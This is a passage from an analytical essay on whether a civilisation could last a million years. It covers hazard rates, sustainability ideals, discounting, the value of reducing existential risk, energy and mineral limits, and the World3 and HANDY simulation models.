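The hazard rate is the probability that a catastrophe happens in a given century if it has not happened before. If it stays at a constant *h* per century, then

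chance of lasting a million years = (1 − *h*)^10,000

An even chance requires a hazard rate of about 1 in 14,400 per century.

| Risk per century | Chance of lasting a million years |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | About 1 in 10^44 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 22,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 37% |
| 1 in 14,400 | 50% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 90% |

Ord estimates the existential risk from all natural hazards together at 1 in 10,000 per century. At that rate, a civilisation that removed every danger of its own making would still probably not last a million years unless it also learned to deflect asteroids and feed itself through a volcanic winter.

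The result is very different if the hazard rate falls over time, and the speed of the fall matters more than the starting level. Suppose the risk starts at 1 in 6, Ord's estimate of the total for this century, and halves every century after that. The chance of surviving a million years is then about 70%, and the chance of surviving for ever is about the same, because the later risks shrink too quickly to add up to much. If the risk instead falls to 1 in 12 in the second century, 1 in 18 in the third and so on, the chance of lasting a million years is about 19%, and it keeps shrinking afterwards.

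Uncertainty about the rate also matters. If the risk per century is equally likely to be 1 in 100 or 1 in 100,000, the chance of lasting a million years is about 45%, nearly all of it from the case where the risk is low. The average of the two risks is about 1 in 200, and if that were the true rate, survival would be almost impossible.

### A sustainable state or a sustainable trajectory

A sustainable state is a way of living that could continue unchanged for a very long time. A sustainable trajectory is a course of development that avoids catastrophe throughout, though none of its stages could last. Bostrom argues that humanity should seek a sustainable trajectory towards technological maturity, and he compares humanity's situation to a rocket's.

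Bostrom thinks humanity is like a rocket in mid-flight. A rocket can stay on its launch pad or coast through space indefinitely, but in between it burns fuel that will soon run out. Reducing the thrust until the rocket only hovers would keep it up longer, but it would still crash. It would be better to burn the fuel faster and escape the Earth's gravity. Bostrom admits that engineers can calculate the best rate at which to burn a rocket's fuel, whereas nobody knows how to minimise existential risk.

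The comparison shows that a practice that cannot last may still be sensible if it leads to one that can. For example, people might burn a finite stock of coal to build the solar panels that replace it. But Bostrom assumes that civilisation can reach a safe state, which would require the hazard rate to fall a long way. Unlike a rocket coasting in space, an advanced civilisation would still need energy, materials and working institutions every year, and its technology might be more dangerous than today's.

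In *Sustainable Timescales*, the physicist Tom Murphy proposes that a practice should be able to continue for at least 10,000 years, roughly as long as farming societies have existed. Otherwise, he argues, civilisation is nearer its end than its beginning. He then asks whether the practice could continue for hundreds of thousands or even millions of years, which would give other species time to adapt. Populations have enough genetic variation to cope with moderate changes of a kind their ancestors met, such as ice ages, but nothing in their past prepared them for pesticides or motorways. Murphy accepts that life on Earth has never been in equilibrium, but wants change to be slow enough for evolution to keep up. He concludes that modern industrial society is incompatible with this.

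The 10,000-year test is reasonable for anyone who wants civilisation to last. The stricter test relies on Murphy's claim that people cannot do without a rich variety of other species. He is right that people depend on species they know little about, but he does not show how much loss would be fatal. Long-deforested countries still have productive farms, which suggests that people can tolerate a good deal of loss, at least for a while. Someone who values other species for their own sake could accept the stricter test however much loss people could survive.

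Bruce Tonn, an American futures researcher, accepts part of each ideal. His *Futures sustainability* (Tonn, 2007) sets out three principles: life on Earth must survive into the distant future, humans or their successors must survive, and life must keep its potential to "transcend oblivion" by settling a planet around another star before the Sun destroys this one. Finding such a planet might take several thousand to hundreds of thousands of years. Like Murphy, Tonn wants to protect biodiversity while allowing ecosystems to evolve. But he would consider a small, contented population living among abundant wildlife a failure if it had used up its concentrated energy sources or lost its science. He thinks people have about 1,000 years to build a technological society that can last.

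### Whether a lasting civilisation can keep growing

Anything that grows by 1% a year becomes about 21,000 times as large in 1,000 years, so physical limits on Earth would stop such growth very early in a million-year period. In *The Sustainability Solution to the Fermi Paradox*, Haqq-Misra and Baum (2009) examined the apparent absence of aliens as possible evidence of a more general limit on growth. The Fermi paradox is that nobody has seen any sign of a spacefaring civilisation, although one could spread across the galaxy in perhaps 1 to 100 million years and the galaxy's disc is about 10 billion years old.

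The Fermi paradox assumes that civilisations expand exponentially, as humans seemed to do on Earth. Haqq-Misra and Baum reply that when human populations expand this way, their growth is often, and perhaps always, unsustainable. Other populations, such as the !Kung San of the Kalahari Desert, grow slowly, and growth of the world's population is slowing too. If exponential growth cannot last, any civilisations out there either grew too slowly to have reached us or expanded and collapsed. The absence of contact would then be a reason for humanity to grow more slowly.

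They claim only that the silence makes it more likely that humanity needs to change course. They acknowledge that a civilisation might collapse for unrelated reasons, such as an asteroid impact, that it might be able to grow safely until it had filled its solar system, and that exponential growth might be possible even though nobody has managed it. Even their limited claim has weak support, because the silence has many possible explanations, including that intelligent life is very rare. One of their examples of collapse, Easter Island, also looks doubtful now.

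Wright, Mullan and colleagues published a rebuttal in *The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies* (2014). They object that reaching a limit might only slow a civilisation's growth, and that an explanation for the silence has to apply to every culture of every species throughout its history. They call failing to meet this condition the "monocultural fallacy". Colonies light years apart could not share an economy or a government, so one could collapse while others carried on. Early humans spread out of Africa in a similar way, since the number of tribes could grow even if some ruined their land.

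Colonies could spread without growing populations. Wright and colleagues calculate that if each colony launched a ship every 10,000 years, and the ships travelled at about the speed of today's space probes, the colonies' descendants would fill the galaxy within a billion years.

This rebuttal succeeds against the argument from silence, but the point about growth still largely stands. Wright and colleagues agree that exponential growth soon meets physical limits, and find it reasonable that an individual long-lived civilisation must eventually stabilise its population. Their slow ships would take about 100,000 years to reach the nearest stars, a tenth of the million years. Unless humanity built much faster ships, it would have to live within the limits of one solar system for at least that long.

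Over a million years, average population growth has to be almost exactly zero, because steady decline would be as fatal as steady growth. A population that shrank by only 0.01% a year would fall from eight billion to one person in about 230,000 years. Tonn and Tonn (2025), in *Medicine, Futures, and the Prevention of Human Extinction*, warn that extinction will follow if world fertility, now about 2.2 children per woman, falls below 2.1 and never recovers.

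### Whether capital can replace nature

Economists disagree about what each generation should leave to the next. Under *weak sustainability*, a generation must pass on at least as much total capital as it received, counting machines, knowledge and nature together. People may use up an oil field if they invest the proceeds in something equally useful. Under *strong sustainability*, some parts of nature have no adequate substitute, so people must preserve them separately.

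In 1974 Robert Solow showed how weak sustainability could work. Suppose that capital earns 30% of income and a finite resource earns 5%, and that output depends on each raised to the power of its share:

output ∝ capital^0.3 × resource^0.05

If use of the resource falls by 99%, output falls by only 21%, and slightly more than doubling the capital makes up the loss. Solow found that a society can keep consumption constant forever in such an economy, as long as capital's share is larger than the resource's. In 1977 John Hartwick added the rule that society should invest all the net income from exhaustible resources.

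Solow's result assumes that a tiny flow of the resource is always enough if there are enough machines. That is plausible for a metal with good substitutes, but not for water or soil. A resource may account for a small share of income because it is cheap today, even if people could not do without most of it. Solow also assumed that capital never wears out. Over a million years, people would have to replace every machine thousands of times and teach every skill to some 40,000 generations, whereas forests regrow on their own.

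The Pacific island of Nauru shows a more ordinary danger. Miners stripped most of the island for phosphate, and the government put part of the income into a trust fund worth more than a billion Australian dollars around 1990. Overspending and bad investments then used up most of the money, and the land remained ruined.

The economist Herman Daly, the best-known defender of strong sustainability, proposed that people should harvest renewable resources no faster than they regenerate and emit waste no faster than nature can absorb it. The environmental scientist Donella Meadows, whom Tonn quotes, gave almost the same rules. These rules give little guidance on metals and fuels, which do not regenerate. Daly proposed using these only as fast as people develop renewable substitutes, which relies on some of the substitution he distrusted. A million-year plan probably needs strong sustainability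 for soil, water and a stable climate, and weak sustainability for most minerals.

### What people owe to distant generations

Every version of these ideals could require sacrifices from people alive now, and Tonn has been arguing for more than 20 years that people have a duty to make such sacrifices. *Distant futures and the environment* (Tonn, 2002) argues for a duty to prevent any catastrophic die-off of species. The argument rests on a duty to maintain life on Earth and on the assumption that such a die-off would kill humans too. That assumption is doubtful because people are spread so widely, but the duty to other life does not depend on it.

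Tonn's later work relies on obligations to future people. In *Obligations to future generations and acceptable risks of human extinction*, Tonn (2009) uses three of them: being fair to future generations, respecting humanity's unfinished business and keeping options open. He concludes that an acceptable risk of extinction is 1 in 10^20 or less. Nobody could meet that standard, because Ord's estimate of the risk per century from natural causes alone is ten thousand trillion times higher. The figure is better read as a sign of how much weight Tonn gives to the future than as a target for policy.

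Tonn also considers whether the rest of life would be better off without humans. It would be only if the chance that another intelligent species evolved, multiplied by the chance that it then settled another planet, exceeded humanity's own chance of settling one. If humanity's chance is 10% and the chance that a successor evolves is 20%, the successor would need a better than 50% chance of settling another planet. Tonn sees no reason to expect it to do that much better than humans. His argument is persuasive if the goal is to spread life beyond the Earth, but not if the goal is to protect the species now alive.

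Moral theories based on harm have trouble with distant generations. Large policies affect who meets whom and therefore who is born, so people living on a hotter Earth in 2500 would mostly not have existed if their ancestors had cut emissions. It is hard to say that those ancestors harmed them. According to the New Statesman (2020), the philosopher Samuel Scheffler avoids the problem by appealing to the concerns of people alive now. He argues that most would despair if they learned that humanity was about to end, and that much of what they do makes sense only if others will carry it on.

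*Human Extinction and Our Obligations to the Past* (2019) argues that people who caused human extinction would wrong the ancestors who made sacrifices for posterity. Both arguments give reasons to avoid extinction soon, but they are weaker over a million years. A cancer researcher's work, for example, would still have been worthwhile if humanity ended 50,000 years later.

### Discounting the future

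Economists usually give future benefits less weight than present ones, and often write the yearly discount rate as

discount rate = δ + η × g

Here *g* is the growth rate of consumption, and η measures how quickly extra money loses its value as people get richer. The controversial term is δ, *pure time preference*, which gives a benefit less weight merely because it comes later. William Nordhaus, an economist who won a Nobel prize for his work on climate change, has used 1.5%. At that rate, a benefit 1,000 years away has about one three-millionth of the weight it would have today. Nicholas Stern's 2006 review for the British government used 0.1%, and only to allow for the chance that humanity dies out. Even at that rate, a benefit 10,000 years away has one 22,000th of the weight it would have today.

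Many philosophers would set pure time preference at zero, because the date of a person's birth does not change how much they suffer. Tonn goes further and calls economic theories that discount moral obligations to future generations irrational and dogmatic.

The main objection to a zero rate is that it could demand almost unlimited sacrifice. If each person now gave up $1,000 so that everyone in the next 40,000 generations gained $1, the total gain would be 40 times the cost even if the population never grew. The economist Kenneth Arrow concluded that people may give some priority to themselves and those close to them. That seems right, but it limits what morality can demand without showing that later lives matter less. Tonn and Tonn acknowledge that people worry about giving up income for strangers they cannot imagine, and suggest speaking of children and grandchildren instead. This may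 persuade people, but it appeals to a concern that fades within a few generations.

Stern's rate has a less controversial basis, which is that a benefit in the year 12,000 is worth nothing if nobody is alive to enjoy it. But if the risk of extinction is uncertain, the very distant future gets more weight than a constant discount rate would give it, because humanity survives that long mainly in the cases where the risk is low.

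### Whether high risk lowers the stakes

This reason for discounting leads to an awkward result for people who think that humanity is in great danger. The philosopher David Thorstad explains it in *High risk, low reward*. Let *v* be the value of one century of human life, and *r* a constant risk of extinction per century. The expected value of the future is

*v* × (1 − *r*) ÷ *r*

At a risk of 20%, the future is worth four centuries like this one. At 0.1%, it is worth almost 1,000. Now suppose that a policy reduces this century's risk by a fraction *f* and leaves later risks unchanged. It raises the chance of surviving the century by *f* × *r*. Surviving is worth *v* ÷ *r*, which is the value of this century plus everything expected to follow. The value of the policy is therefore

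*f* × *r* × (*v* ÷ *r*) = *f* × *v*

If the risk of extinction is the same in every century, halving it for this century alone is worth half a century of human life, whether the risk is 20% or 2%. Halving a higher risk raises the chance of survival by more, but survivors can expect a proportionally shorter future because they face the same risk again in the next century.

Thorstad tries several changes in assumptions that might raise the value of reducing risk. If the value of each century grows in proportion to the time elapsed, cutting a 20% risk by a tenth is worth half of the present century. Cutting a 0.2% risk by a tenth is worth 50 centuries. A policy that cuts a starting risk of 20% by a tenth in every future century is worth only five-ninths of a century.

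Ord estimated a 1 in 6 chance of existential catastrophe this century, with climate change contributing 1 in 1,000. In the basic model, removing the climate risk would therefore be worth 0.6% of a century, or about seven months of humanity living at today's level. For someone who expects the total risk to stay that high, the strongest reason to cut emissions is the harm that warming will do to people over the next few centuries.

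Pessimists usually reply that humanity is living through the *time of perils* that Halstead mentions, an idea from Carl Sagan. On this view, the risk will fall to a low level once people learn to control their most powerful technology. The table gives Thorstad's values, in centuries of human life, for cutting this century's risk by a tenth from a starting level of 20%.

| Later risk per century | Danger lasts 2 centuries | 10 centuries | 50 centuries |
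|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1.6 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 16 | 2.8 | 0.1 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 160 | 26.9 | 0.1 |

The reply therefore works only if the period of danger is short and the later risk is very low. Thorstad compares someone who faces a 20% chance of dying on each day of a weekend with someone who faces the same daily risk for a year. The first person should do everything possible to survive, while the second will almost certainly die and might as well enjoy the time left.

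He examines three reasons to expect such a fall in risk:

- *Wisdom.* Ord hopes that humanity will acquire virtues such as patience and unity. Thorstad answers that several countries already have at least 5% of the world's people, so uniting the world would make survival at most 20 times as important to them.
- *Wealth.* Leopold Aschenbrenner's economic model shows that richer societies should spend more on safety, which eventually drives the risk towards zero. Thorstad objects that the model blames consumption for the danger, whereas pessimists mostly blame new technology, and that it assumes societies spend their money optimally.
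- *Space.* Settlements on other planets would protect humanity from asteroids and supervolcanoes. Thorstad doubts that they would soon protect it from engineered germs or hostile AI, which pessimists fear more.

Environmental risk fits the time-of-perils view better than most other risks do. Consumption drives climate change, Thorstad accepts that growing wealth may be enough to prevent the most extreme warming, and the supply of fossil fuel is finite. But damage such as lost species and altered ice sheets lasts far longer than the emissions, so a lower risk from new warming would not remove the risk from past warming.

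Defenders can also reply that the time of perils matters even if it is unlikely. If there is a 10% chance that the danger lasts two centuries and the later risk is 1 in 10,000, that possibility alone adds 16 centuries to the expected value of the policy. Thorstad has good reasons to doubt the arguments for a steep fall in risk, but they do not make such a fall unlikely enough to ignore. His result is strongest against anyone who is sure the risk will stay high.

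### Present harm for the sake of a vast future

People who believe the future is extremely valuable might use that belief to excuse terrible acts. Torres says in Caddy's *Is There a Best Way to Think About the Future of Earth?* that a true believer who saw someone as an obstacle to a wonderful future might think violence or even genocide justified, as followers of earlier utopian movements did. Torres recommends looking a century or a millennium ahead, and cherishing valuable things without trying to maximise them. The Conversation's *Climate crisis and the dangers of tech-obsessed long-termism* similarly argues for thinking 1,000 years ahead.

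In *Response to Recent Criticisms of Longtermism*, Avital Balwit, then a researcher at Bostrom's institute in Oxford, shows that Torres quoted Bostrom ranking existential risk as the top priority but left out his qualification that this applied "for standard utilitarians". Haydn Belfield argues in *Response to Torres' 'The Case Against Longtermism'* that longtermists have acknowledged moral constraints and do not need total utilitarianism. Greaves and MacAskill's principle, quoted in *In Defense of Stakes-Sensitivity*, applies only where there are "no serious side-constraints", such as a duty not to kill. In *A Harmful Idea*, Torres rejects nearly all of Balwit's account.

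Balwit and Belfield are right that longtermism does not logically require violence. But many people who believe in moral constraints also think that high enough stakes can override them, and the stakes are enormous if the future holds trillions of lives. It is therefore reasonable to worry that longtermism could be used to justify violence. The best safeguards are to treat some constraints as absolute and to distrust anyone who claims to know what an atrocity would achieve in 10,000 years. Thorstad's argument also helps, because a future that humanity is unlikely to reach is a weaker excuse for violence.

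### Disagreements about facts and about values

Balwit separates three questions about climate change: whether longtermists care about it, whether it could cause extinction or permanent collapse, and whether to call it an existential risk. The other disputes also involve both facts and values.

| Dispute | Question of fact | Question of value |
|---|---|---|
| Sustainable state or trajectory | Does risk fall as technology matures? | Is a small, stable society a success? |
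| Weak or strong sustainability | Which natural systems can people replace? | Does nature matter apart from its uses? |
| Discounting | Will there be people to benefit? | Do later lives count for less? |
| Value of reducing existential risk | How long will the danger last? | How good is it for more people to exist? |
| Torres and the longtermists | Do visions of a vast future lead people to excuse harm? | Can future benefits override present rights? |

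The disagreement over the Fermi paradox is entirely about facts, though there may never be enough evidence to settle it. Most of the other disagreements would continue even if everyone agreed on the facts. If someone proved that risk would fall steeply once technology matured, Thorstad would have to value reducing it today much more highly, but Murphy could still object that humanity had become safe by harming other species.

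*Beyond Existential Risk* suggests that survival alone may be too narrow an aim. Values, institutions and the division of resources could become fixed this century and shape civilisation indefinitely. A society that lasted a million years under a cruel government would pass every survival test in this section, so counting it as a failure requires a judgement about values.

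## Energy, minerals and simulation models over a million years

Any civilisation that lasted a million years would need energy, metals and food throughout, whatever its values. Arithmetic is enough to rule out some ways of supplying them.

People used just over 600 exajoules of energy in 2025, an average of 19 terawatts (TW, or trillion watts), according to the Energy Institute's *Statistical Review of World Energy 2026*. Fossil fuels supplied 86% of this energy, and total use rose by 1.7% that year. If use grew by only 1% a year, it would reach about 400,000 TW in 1,000 years, more than three times the sunlight that the Earth absorbs.

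### Growth and waste heat

Nearly all the energy people use ends up as heat. This waste heat now averages about 0.04 watts per square metre of the Earth's surface, compared with 2.7 watts of heating from the greenhouse gases people have added, as Balbi and Lingam (2024), in *Waste Heat and Habitability*, report. At a constant growth rate,

years to reach a given level = ln(level ÷ present level) ÷ ln(1 + growth rate)

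| Waste heat equals | 1% growth | 1.7% growth | 2.3% growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today's greenhouse heating (2.7 watts) | 430 years | 250 years | 190 years |
| The gap to the runaway greenhouse limit (about 40 watts) | 700 years | 410 years | 310 years |
| All absorbed sunlight (240 watts) | 880 years | 520 years | 390 years |

Balbi and Lingam conclude that a planet whose inhabitants increase their energy use by about 1% a year would become uninhabitable within about 1,000 years. Efficiency gains that cut waste heat tenfold would delay this by only about 230 years at that growth rate.

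Solar power adds less heat than nuclear power because most of the sunlight would have warmed the ground anyway. It adds some heat because panels are darker than the pale ground they replace. With perfect panels, this extra heat would be about 30% of the power collected, but real panels convert only about a fifth of the sunlight into electricity. A panel that reflects 5% of the light adds more heat than the electricity it produces if it covers desert that reflected 30%. On darker ground that reflects 15%, the added heat is about half the electricity produced.

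In *Limits to economic growth*, Tom Murphy calculates that if energy use grew by 2.3% a year, it would heat the Earth's surface to the boiling point of water in just over 400 years. He uses the calculation to show that such growth must stop, not as a forecast.

Abbot and Malani (2025), in *Revisiting the physical limits to economic growth*, reply that energy use and income need not grow together. They write:

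growth in energy use = population growth + growth in income per person − growth in output per unit of energy

Between 1965 and 2020, energy use grew by 2.07% a year. Population grew by 1.54% a year and income per person by 1.73%, while the energy used per unit of income fell by 1.2%. If population stopped growing and the other two trends continued, energy use would grow by 0.53% a year and the heat limit would be 1,500 to 2,000 years away. If income per person also grew by only 1.2% a year, energy use would not grow at all. In a fuller model, where more workers produce more ideas but each advance makes the next one harder, the limit is reached in under 100 years or never, depending mostly on how quickly research gets harder. "Never" here means not for at least a thousand years.

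Continuing the efficiency trend for those thousand years would mean getting about 150,000 times as much economic value from each unit of energy. Murphy doubts that efficiency can go very far, because electric motors are already 80–90% efficient and LED lamps are within a factor of three of the theoretical limit. He also does not think that services can grow indefinitely around a fixed supply of goods. If physical goods made up half of the economy and services then provided all growth, at 2.3% a year, goods would be 0.5% of the economy after 200 years, and one rich person could buy all the food and raise the price.

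Abbot and Malani show that income growth could outlast growth in energy use, but their argument covers a millennium. Dutil and Dumas (2007), in *Sustainability*, calculate that energy use could grow by an average of only a few parts per million a year over a million years. Moving industry into space would relax the limit on Earth, as Abbot and Malani point out, but the people who stayed would still need a nearly constant supply of energy.

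### Energy sources that could last

Fossil fuels cannot supply 19 TW for more than a few centuries. The table lists sources that could last much longer. The sunlight figure is based on the 240 watts Earth absorbs per square metre, and the wind estimate comes from a 2011 study by Lee Miller and colleagues. The plant figure comes from Dutil and Dumas, and the uranium figure from Cohen's *Breeder reactors* (1983).

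| Source | Possible supply | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Sunlight | 122,000 TW absorbed by the Earth | Storing energy and replacing equipment |
| Wind over land | 18–68 TW | Large-scale use slows the wind |
| Plants | About 10 TW | Competes with food and wild habitat |
| Uranium from seawater, in breeder reactors | 16 TW of electricity | Cost, and guarding plutonium |
| Fusion of deuterium from seawater | Limited only by waste heat | Nobody has built a commercial plant |

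Sunlight is the easiest energy source to rely on because people already use it widely. Solar panels generated 8.7% of the world's electricity in 2025, 30% more than the year before. To supply 19 TW, panels that produced an average of 40 watts per square metre would need about 475,000 square kilometres, slightly less than the area of Spain. But people would have to keep replacing the panels as they wore out.

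A breeder reactor turns the common form of uranium, which ordinary reactors mostly leave unused, into plutonium that it can burn, so it gets about 100 times as much energy from each tonne of uranium as they do. By Cohen's figures, the oceans hold 4.6 billion tonnes of uranium and rivers add 32,000 tonnes a year. Supplying 19 TW of heat would take about 7,000 tonnes a year, so the uranium already in the oceans would last more than 600,000 years, and rivers would add over four times the amount used. The University of Manchester's *Nuclear power* gives a higher inflow, 76,000 tonnes a year.

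Cohen's argument that there is enough fuel is strong, but his argument about cost is weaker. He argued that breeders need so little uranium that, even at $1,000 a pound, uranium would add less than 1% to the price of electricity. But the main cost is the reactor, and breeders remain uneconomic more than 40 years later. Nobody extracts uranium from seawater on an industrial scale. Breeders also produce plutonium, which can fuel bombs, and people would have to keep it secure for a million years.

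Dutil and Dumas consider deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen, to be the only fuel that could power a civilisation for a billion years. The oceans contain enough for more than 20 billion years at today's rate of energy use, if people learn to fuse it with itself. That is harder than fusing it with tritium, the reaction most planned power plants would use.

Energy is unlikely to be the binding limit on a civilisation that stops growing, but its solar panels, cables and reactors would still need metals.

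### Keeping metals in use

Recycling loses some metal every time. If 90% survives each cycle, only about a tenth is left after 22 cycles, which takes 660 years if products last 30 years. A million years contains about 33,000 such cycles, so keeping half of the original stock would require losing no more than about 21 grams per tonne each time, a recovery rate of 99.998%.

Current practice falls far short of that. In a 2011 report for the UN Environment Programme, Thomas Graedel and colleagues found that people recovered more than half of the metal from discarded products for only 18 of the 60 metals they studied. Some uses scatter metal beyond recovery, as when brake pads wear into dust.

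A civilisation could instead replace its losses by mining:

new metal needed each year = stock in use × share lost per cycle ÷ product life

Suppose ten billion people each had 200 kilograms of copper in wires, pipes and machines, roughly the level in rich countries. If products lasted 30 years and people recovered 99% of the copper in them, they would need about 670,000 tonnes of new copper a year, about 3% of what mines produce today. US government geologists have estimated that the world has about 5.6 billion tonnes of copper in known and undiscovered deposits, which would last about 8,400 years at that rate. With 90% recovery, it would last about 840 years.

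After that, people would have to use ordinary rock, which contains about 28 grams of copper per tonne, so each tonne of copper would take about 36,000 tonnes of rock. The geologist Brian Skinner argued in the 1970s that the energy needed jumps at this point, because the copper atoms are scattered inside other minerals and crushing cannot separate them. Melting a tonne of rock takes about 1.6 gigajoules, so producing a tonne of copper would take around 60,000 gigajoules, about a thousand times as much as now.

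Replacing a 1% loss would take about 7% of the energy the world uses today, and replacing a 10% loss would take two-thirds. These figures are rough, and a chemical process might use less energy than melting. Even with 99% recovery, a million years of mining would remove the equivalent of a layer about 60 metres thick from all the Earth's land.

The rock would contain its own fuel, because a tonne of average crust holds about 2.7 grams of uranium, from which breeder reactors could get about 230 gigajoules of heat, nine times as much as from a tonne of coal. Seawater is useless as a source of copper, because the oceans hold only about 15 years' worth of current mine output, but it is an excellent source of magnesium, which companies have extracted from it since the 1940s.

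Using less copper would be easier. Aluminium makes up about 8% of the crust and conducts electricity well enough for most power lines. A million-year civilisation would probably build mainly with aluminium, iron, magnesium and silicon, and keep scarce metals for jobs where nothing else works.

### Phosphorus and soil

No crop can grow without phosphorus, and farmers get most of what they add from phosphate rock. The US government estimates reserves at about 74 billion tonnes and yearly production at about 240 million, which gives about 310 years of supply at the current rate. More than two-thirds of the reserves are in Morocco and Western Sahara. Use grew by 2.9% a year between 1960 and 2019, according to Abbot and Malani. Companies will find more rock and mine poorer deposits, but for today's reserves to last a million years, people would have to use them about 3,000 times more slowly.

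Dana Cordell and colleagues estimated in 2009 that a fifth of the phosphorus mined for food production reaches the food people eat. The rest stays in soil, washes into rivers or leaves farms in manure and crop waste. People excrete nearly all the phosphorus they eat, and most of it never returns to a field.

Rock also releases phosphorus as it weathers. If the bedrock under the world's 15 million square kilometres of cropland turned into soil at 0.03 millimetres a year, it would release about 0.8 million tonnes of phosphorus annually. Ten billion people would eat about 5 million tonnes a year. A permanent farming system could therefore lose no more than about a sixth of the phosphorus in its food, unless people also spread crushed rock on the fields. Recycling the rest would be demanding but possible, since sewage works and manure pits already collect much of the phosphorus.

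Soil loss is harder to reverse. In 2007 the geologist David Montgomery compiled measurements from around the world and found that ploughed fields lost about 1 millimetre more soil a year than formed. A metre of soil would last 1,000 years at that rate. Farming without ploughing cut erosion to around a tenth of a millimetre a year, but soil typically forms at only 0.02 to 0.04 millimetres a year, so a metre might still disappear within 20,000 years. Flat land, terraces and perennial crops can bring erosion below the rate at which soil forms, and rivers renew some valley floors with silt.

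People on the small Pacific island of Tikopia have managed this kind of change. According to Dutil and Dumas, the first settlers cleared forest, eroded the soil and depleted the fish, but their descendants gave up slash-and-burn farming and planted an artificial ecosystem modelled on the natural one. They also removed their pigs, which damaged gardens. The islanders have lived there for three millennia, but they kept their population near 1,300 partly by infanticide, so few people would want to copy the whole system.

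### Can substitution remove the limits?

The economist Nicholas Georgescu-Roegen argued in 1971 that economics had ignored thermodynamics. The economy takes in concentrated, low-entropy energy and materials and turns them into what his book *The Entropy Law and the Economic Process* called "irrevocable waste", as *Econophysics and the Entropic Foundations of Economics* recounts. Sunlight postpones the limit for energy but does not remove it. He also argued that metals disperse until nobody can use them and that complete recycling is impossible.

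On the other side stood Solow's model, in which machines make up for a dwindling resource. Joseph Stiglitz added technical progress to such models in 1974. He showed that consumption per person could last if

rate of technical progress ÷ population growth rate ≥ resource's share of income

With progress of 1% a year and a resource share of 5%, this condition allows the population to grow by up to 20% a year indefinitely, doubling about every four years. No planet could support that, so the formula must fail at some point.

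The argument that machines can replace scarce resources fails because of an assumption about the *elasticity of substitution*, which measures how easily one input replaces another. Solow and Stiglitz set it at 1. At that value or above, enough machines can make up for almost any shortage. Below 1, each further replacement gets harder. If the resource share is 5%, a 99% cut in the resource reduces output by 21% in Solow's formula, but by 83% in a formula with an elasticity of 0.5. In the second formula, even unlimited machines could restore output to only a fifth of its old level.

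Abbot and Malani find evidence of substitution in the use of 18 commodities since about 1960. Use of aluminium grew much faster than use of energy, while use of lead, tin and land grew more slowly, and prices stayed roughly level. But use of all 18 still rose. Their calculation of how far production shifted between inputs also assumes an elasticity of substitution of 1, so it cannot test whether the true value is lower.

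The two sides were partly discussing different periods. When Herman Daly revived the dispute in 1997, Stiglitz answered that such models addressed roughly the next 50 or 60 years. That is a fair defence, but it means the models cannot show what is possible over a million years. Georgescu-Roegen's law of matter also fails, because the Earth receives energy from outside, and with enough energy people can extract any element from ordinary rock, as the physicist Robert Ayres argued in 1999. The copper example supports Ayres's claim that this is possible in principle, but also Georgescu-Roegen's concern about how difficult it would be. Substitution does not help with phosphorus or the energy limit, and for soil it would mean growing staple crops without fields.

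### World3

Estimating the supply of each resource separately leaves out the ways shortages interact. For example, a farmer short of phosphorus may plough more land and lose more soil. Simulations can include these interactions and show which changes turn a collapse into a stable outcome under given assumptions. They cannot give the date or probability of a collapse unless their parameters are well measured.

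World3, the model behind *The Limits to Growth*, tracks population, industrial capital, farmland, non-renewable resources and pollution. Population and capital each grow through a reinforcing loop, since more people have more children and more factories produce more machines. Other loops slow growth. As the richest ores run out, for example, industry must spend more of its capital on mining and has less to invest elsewhere. These loops act late, because pollution takes years to do harm and young populations keep growing after birth rates fall. Population and capital in the model therefore tend to overshoot their limits and then collapse.

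In the standard run, resource shortages cause a collapse in the 21st century. Kümmel (2024), in *Entropy and the Limits to Growth*, dates the collapse to around 2030. With twice the resources, pollution causes the collapse instead. Murphy reports that growth still reversed when the team combined doubled resources with heavy recycling, strict pollution controls and better technology. Only runs that also limited births and industrial output, starting in 1975, avoided collapse.

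Economists objected that the model had no prices and assumed too little technical progress. In 1973 a team at the University of Sussex found that steady improvements of a percent or two a year in finding resources, recycling and controlling pollution could remove the collapse from the model's projections. That is a serious objection to a forecast for 2030, but improvements at that rate could not continue for a million years.

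Later researchers compared the runs with real data. Graham Turner found in 2008 that 30 years of figures matched the standard run best. In 2021 Gaya Herrington found the closest match with two runs, one that doubled resources and ends in collapse, and one that assumed rapid technical progress and ends in a milder decline. The stabilised world matched worst. Murphy argues that the collapsing runs shouldn't be dismissed, because the data have not clearly departed from them. But the runs hardly diverged before about 2020, so a good match until then is weak evidence of which path the world will follow.

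Kümmel attributes the collapse in World3 to the laws of thermodynamics in the model, but World3 has no separate account of energy, so the collapse comes from its feedback loops and delays. Badoual, Grammaticos and colleagues (2026), in *The HANDY model with non-renewable resources and societal effects*, object that nobody can reliably set the hundreds of variables and thousands of parameters in such a model. They prefer a model small enough to analyse completely.

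### HANDY

Safa Motesharrei, Jorge Rivas and Eugenia Kalnay published the Human and Nature Dynamics model, or HANDY, in 2014. It has four quantities: commoners, elites, nature and stored wealth. Commoners do the work, and elites take most of the wealth. The modelled society can collapse because people exhaust nature, or because elites take so much that commoners starve while nature is still healthy.

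Badoual and colleagues dropped the division into classes and added non-renewable resources. With *x* for population, *y* for renewable resources, *z* for stored reserves and *w* for non-renewable resources, their equations for the rate of change of each are, in slightly simplified form:

- population: *A* × *x*
- renewable resources: *y* × (*C* − *y*) − *h* × *x* × *y* ÷ (*x* + *y*)
- reserves: *h* × *x* × *y* ÷ (*x* + *y*) + *g* × *x* × *w* ÷ (*x* + *w*) − *B* × *x*
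- non-renewable resources: −*g* × *x* × *w* ÷ (*x* + *w*)

*A* is the population's growth rate, which turns negative when reserves per person run low, and *B* is consumption per person. *C* is nature's capacity, and *h* and *g* measure how hard people work each kind of resource. A lasting population is possible only after the non-renewable resources are gone, and only if *h* is larger than *B* but smaller than *B* + *C*, so that people can produce more than they consume without taking more than nature can replace.

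With *C* and *h* set at 1 and *B* at 0.6, the population settles at 0.4 and nature at 60% of its capacity. With *B* at 1.5, the population dies out. Tripling the stock of non-renewable resources raises the peak population and delays the collapse but does not prevent it. A society with a very large stock can therefore look stable for a long time even though it will eventually collapse.

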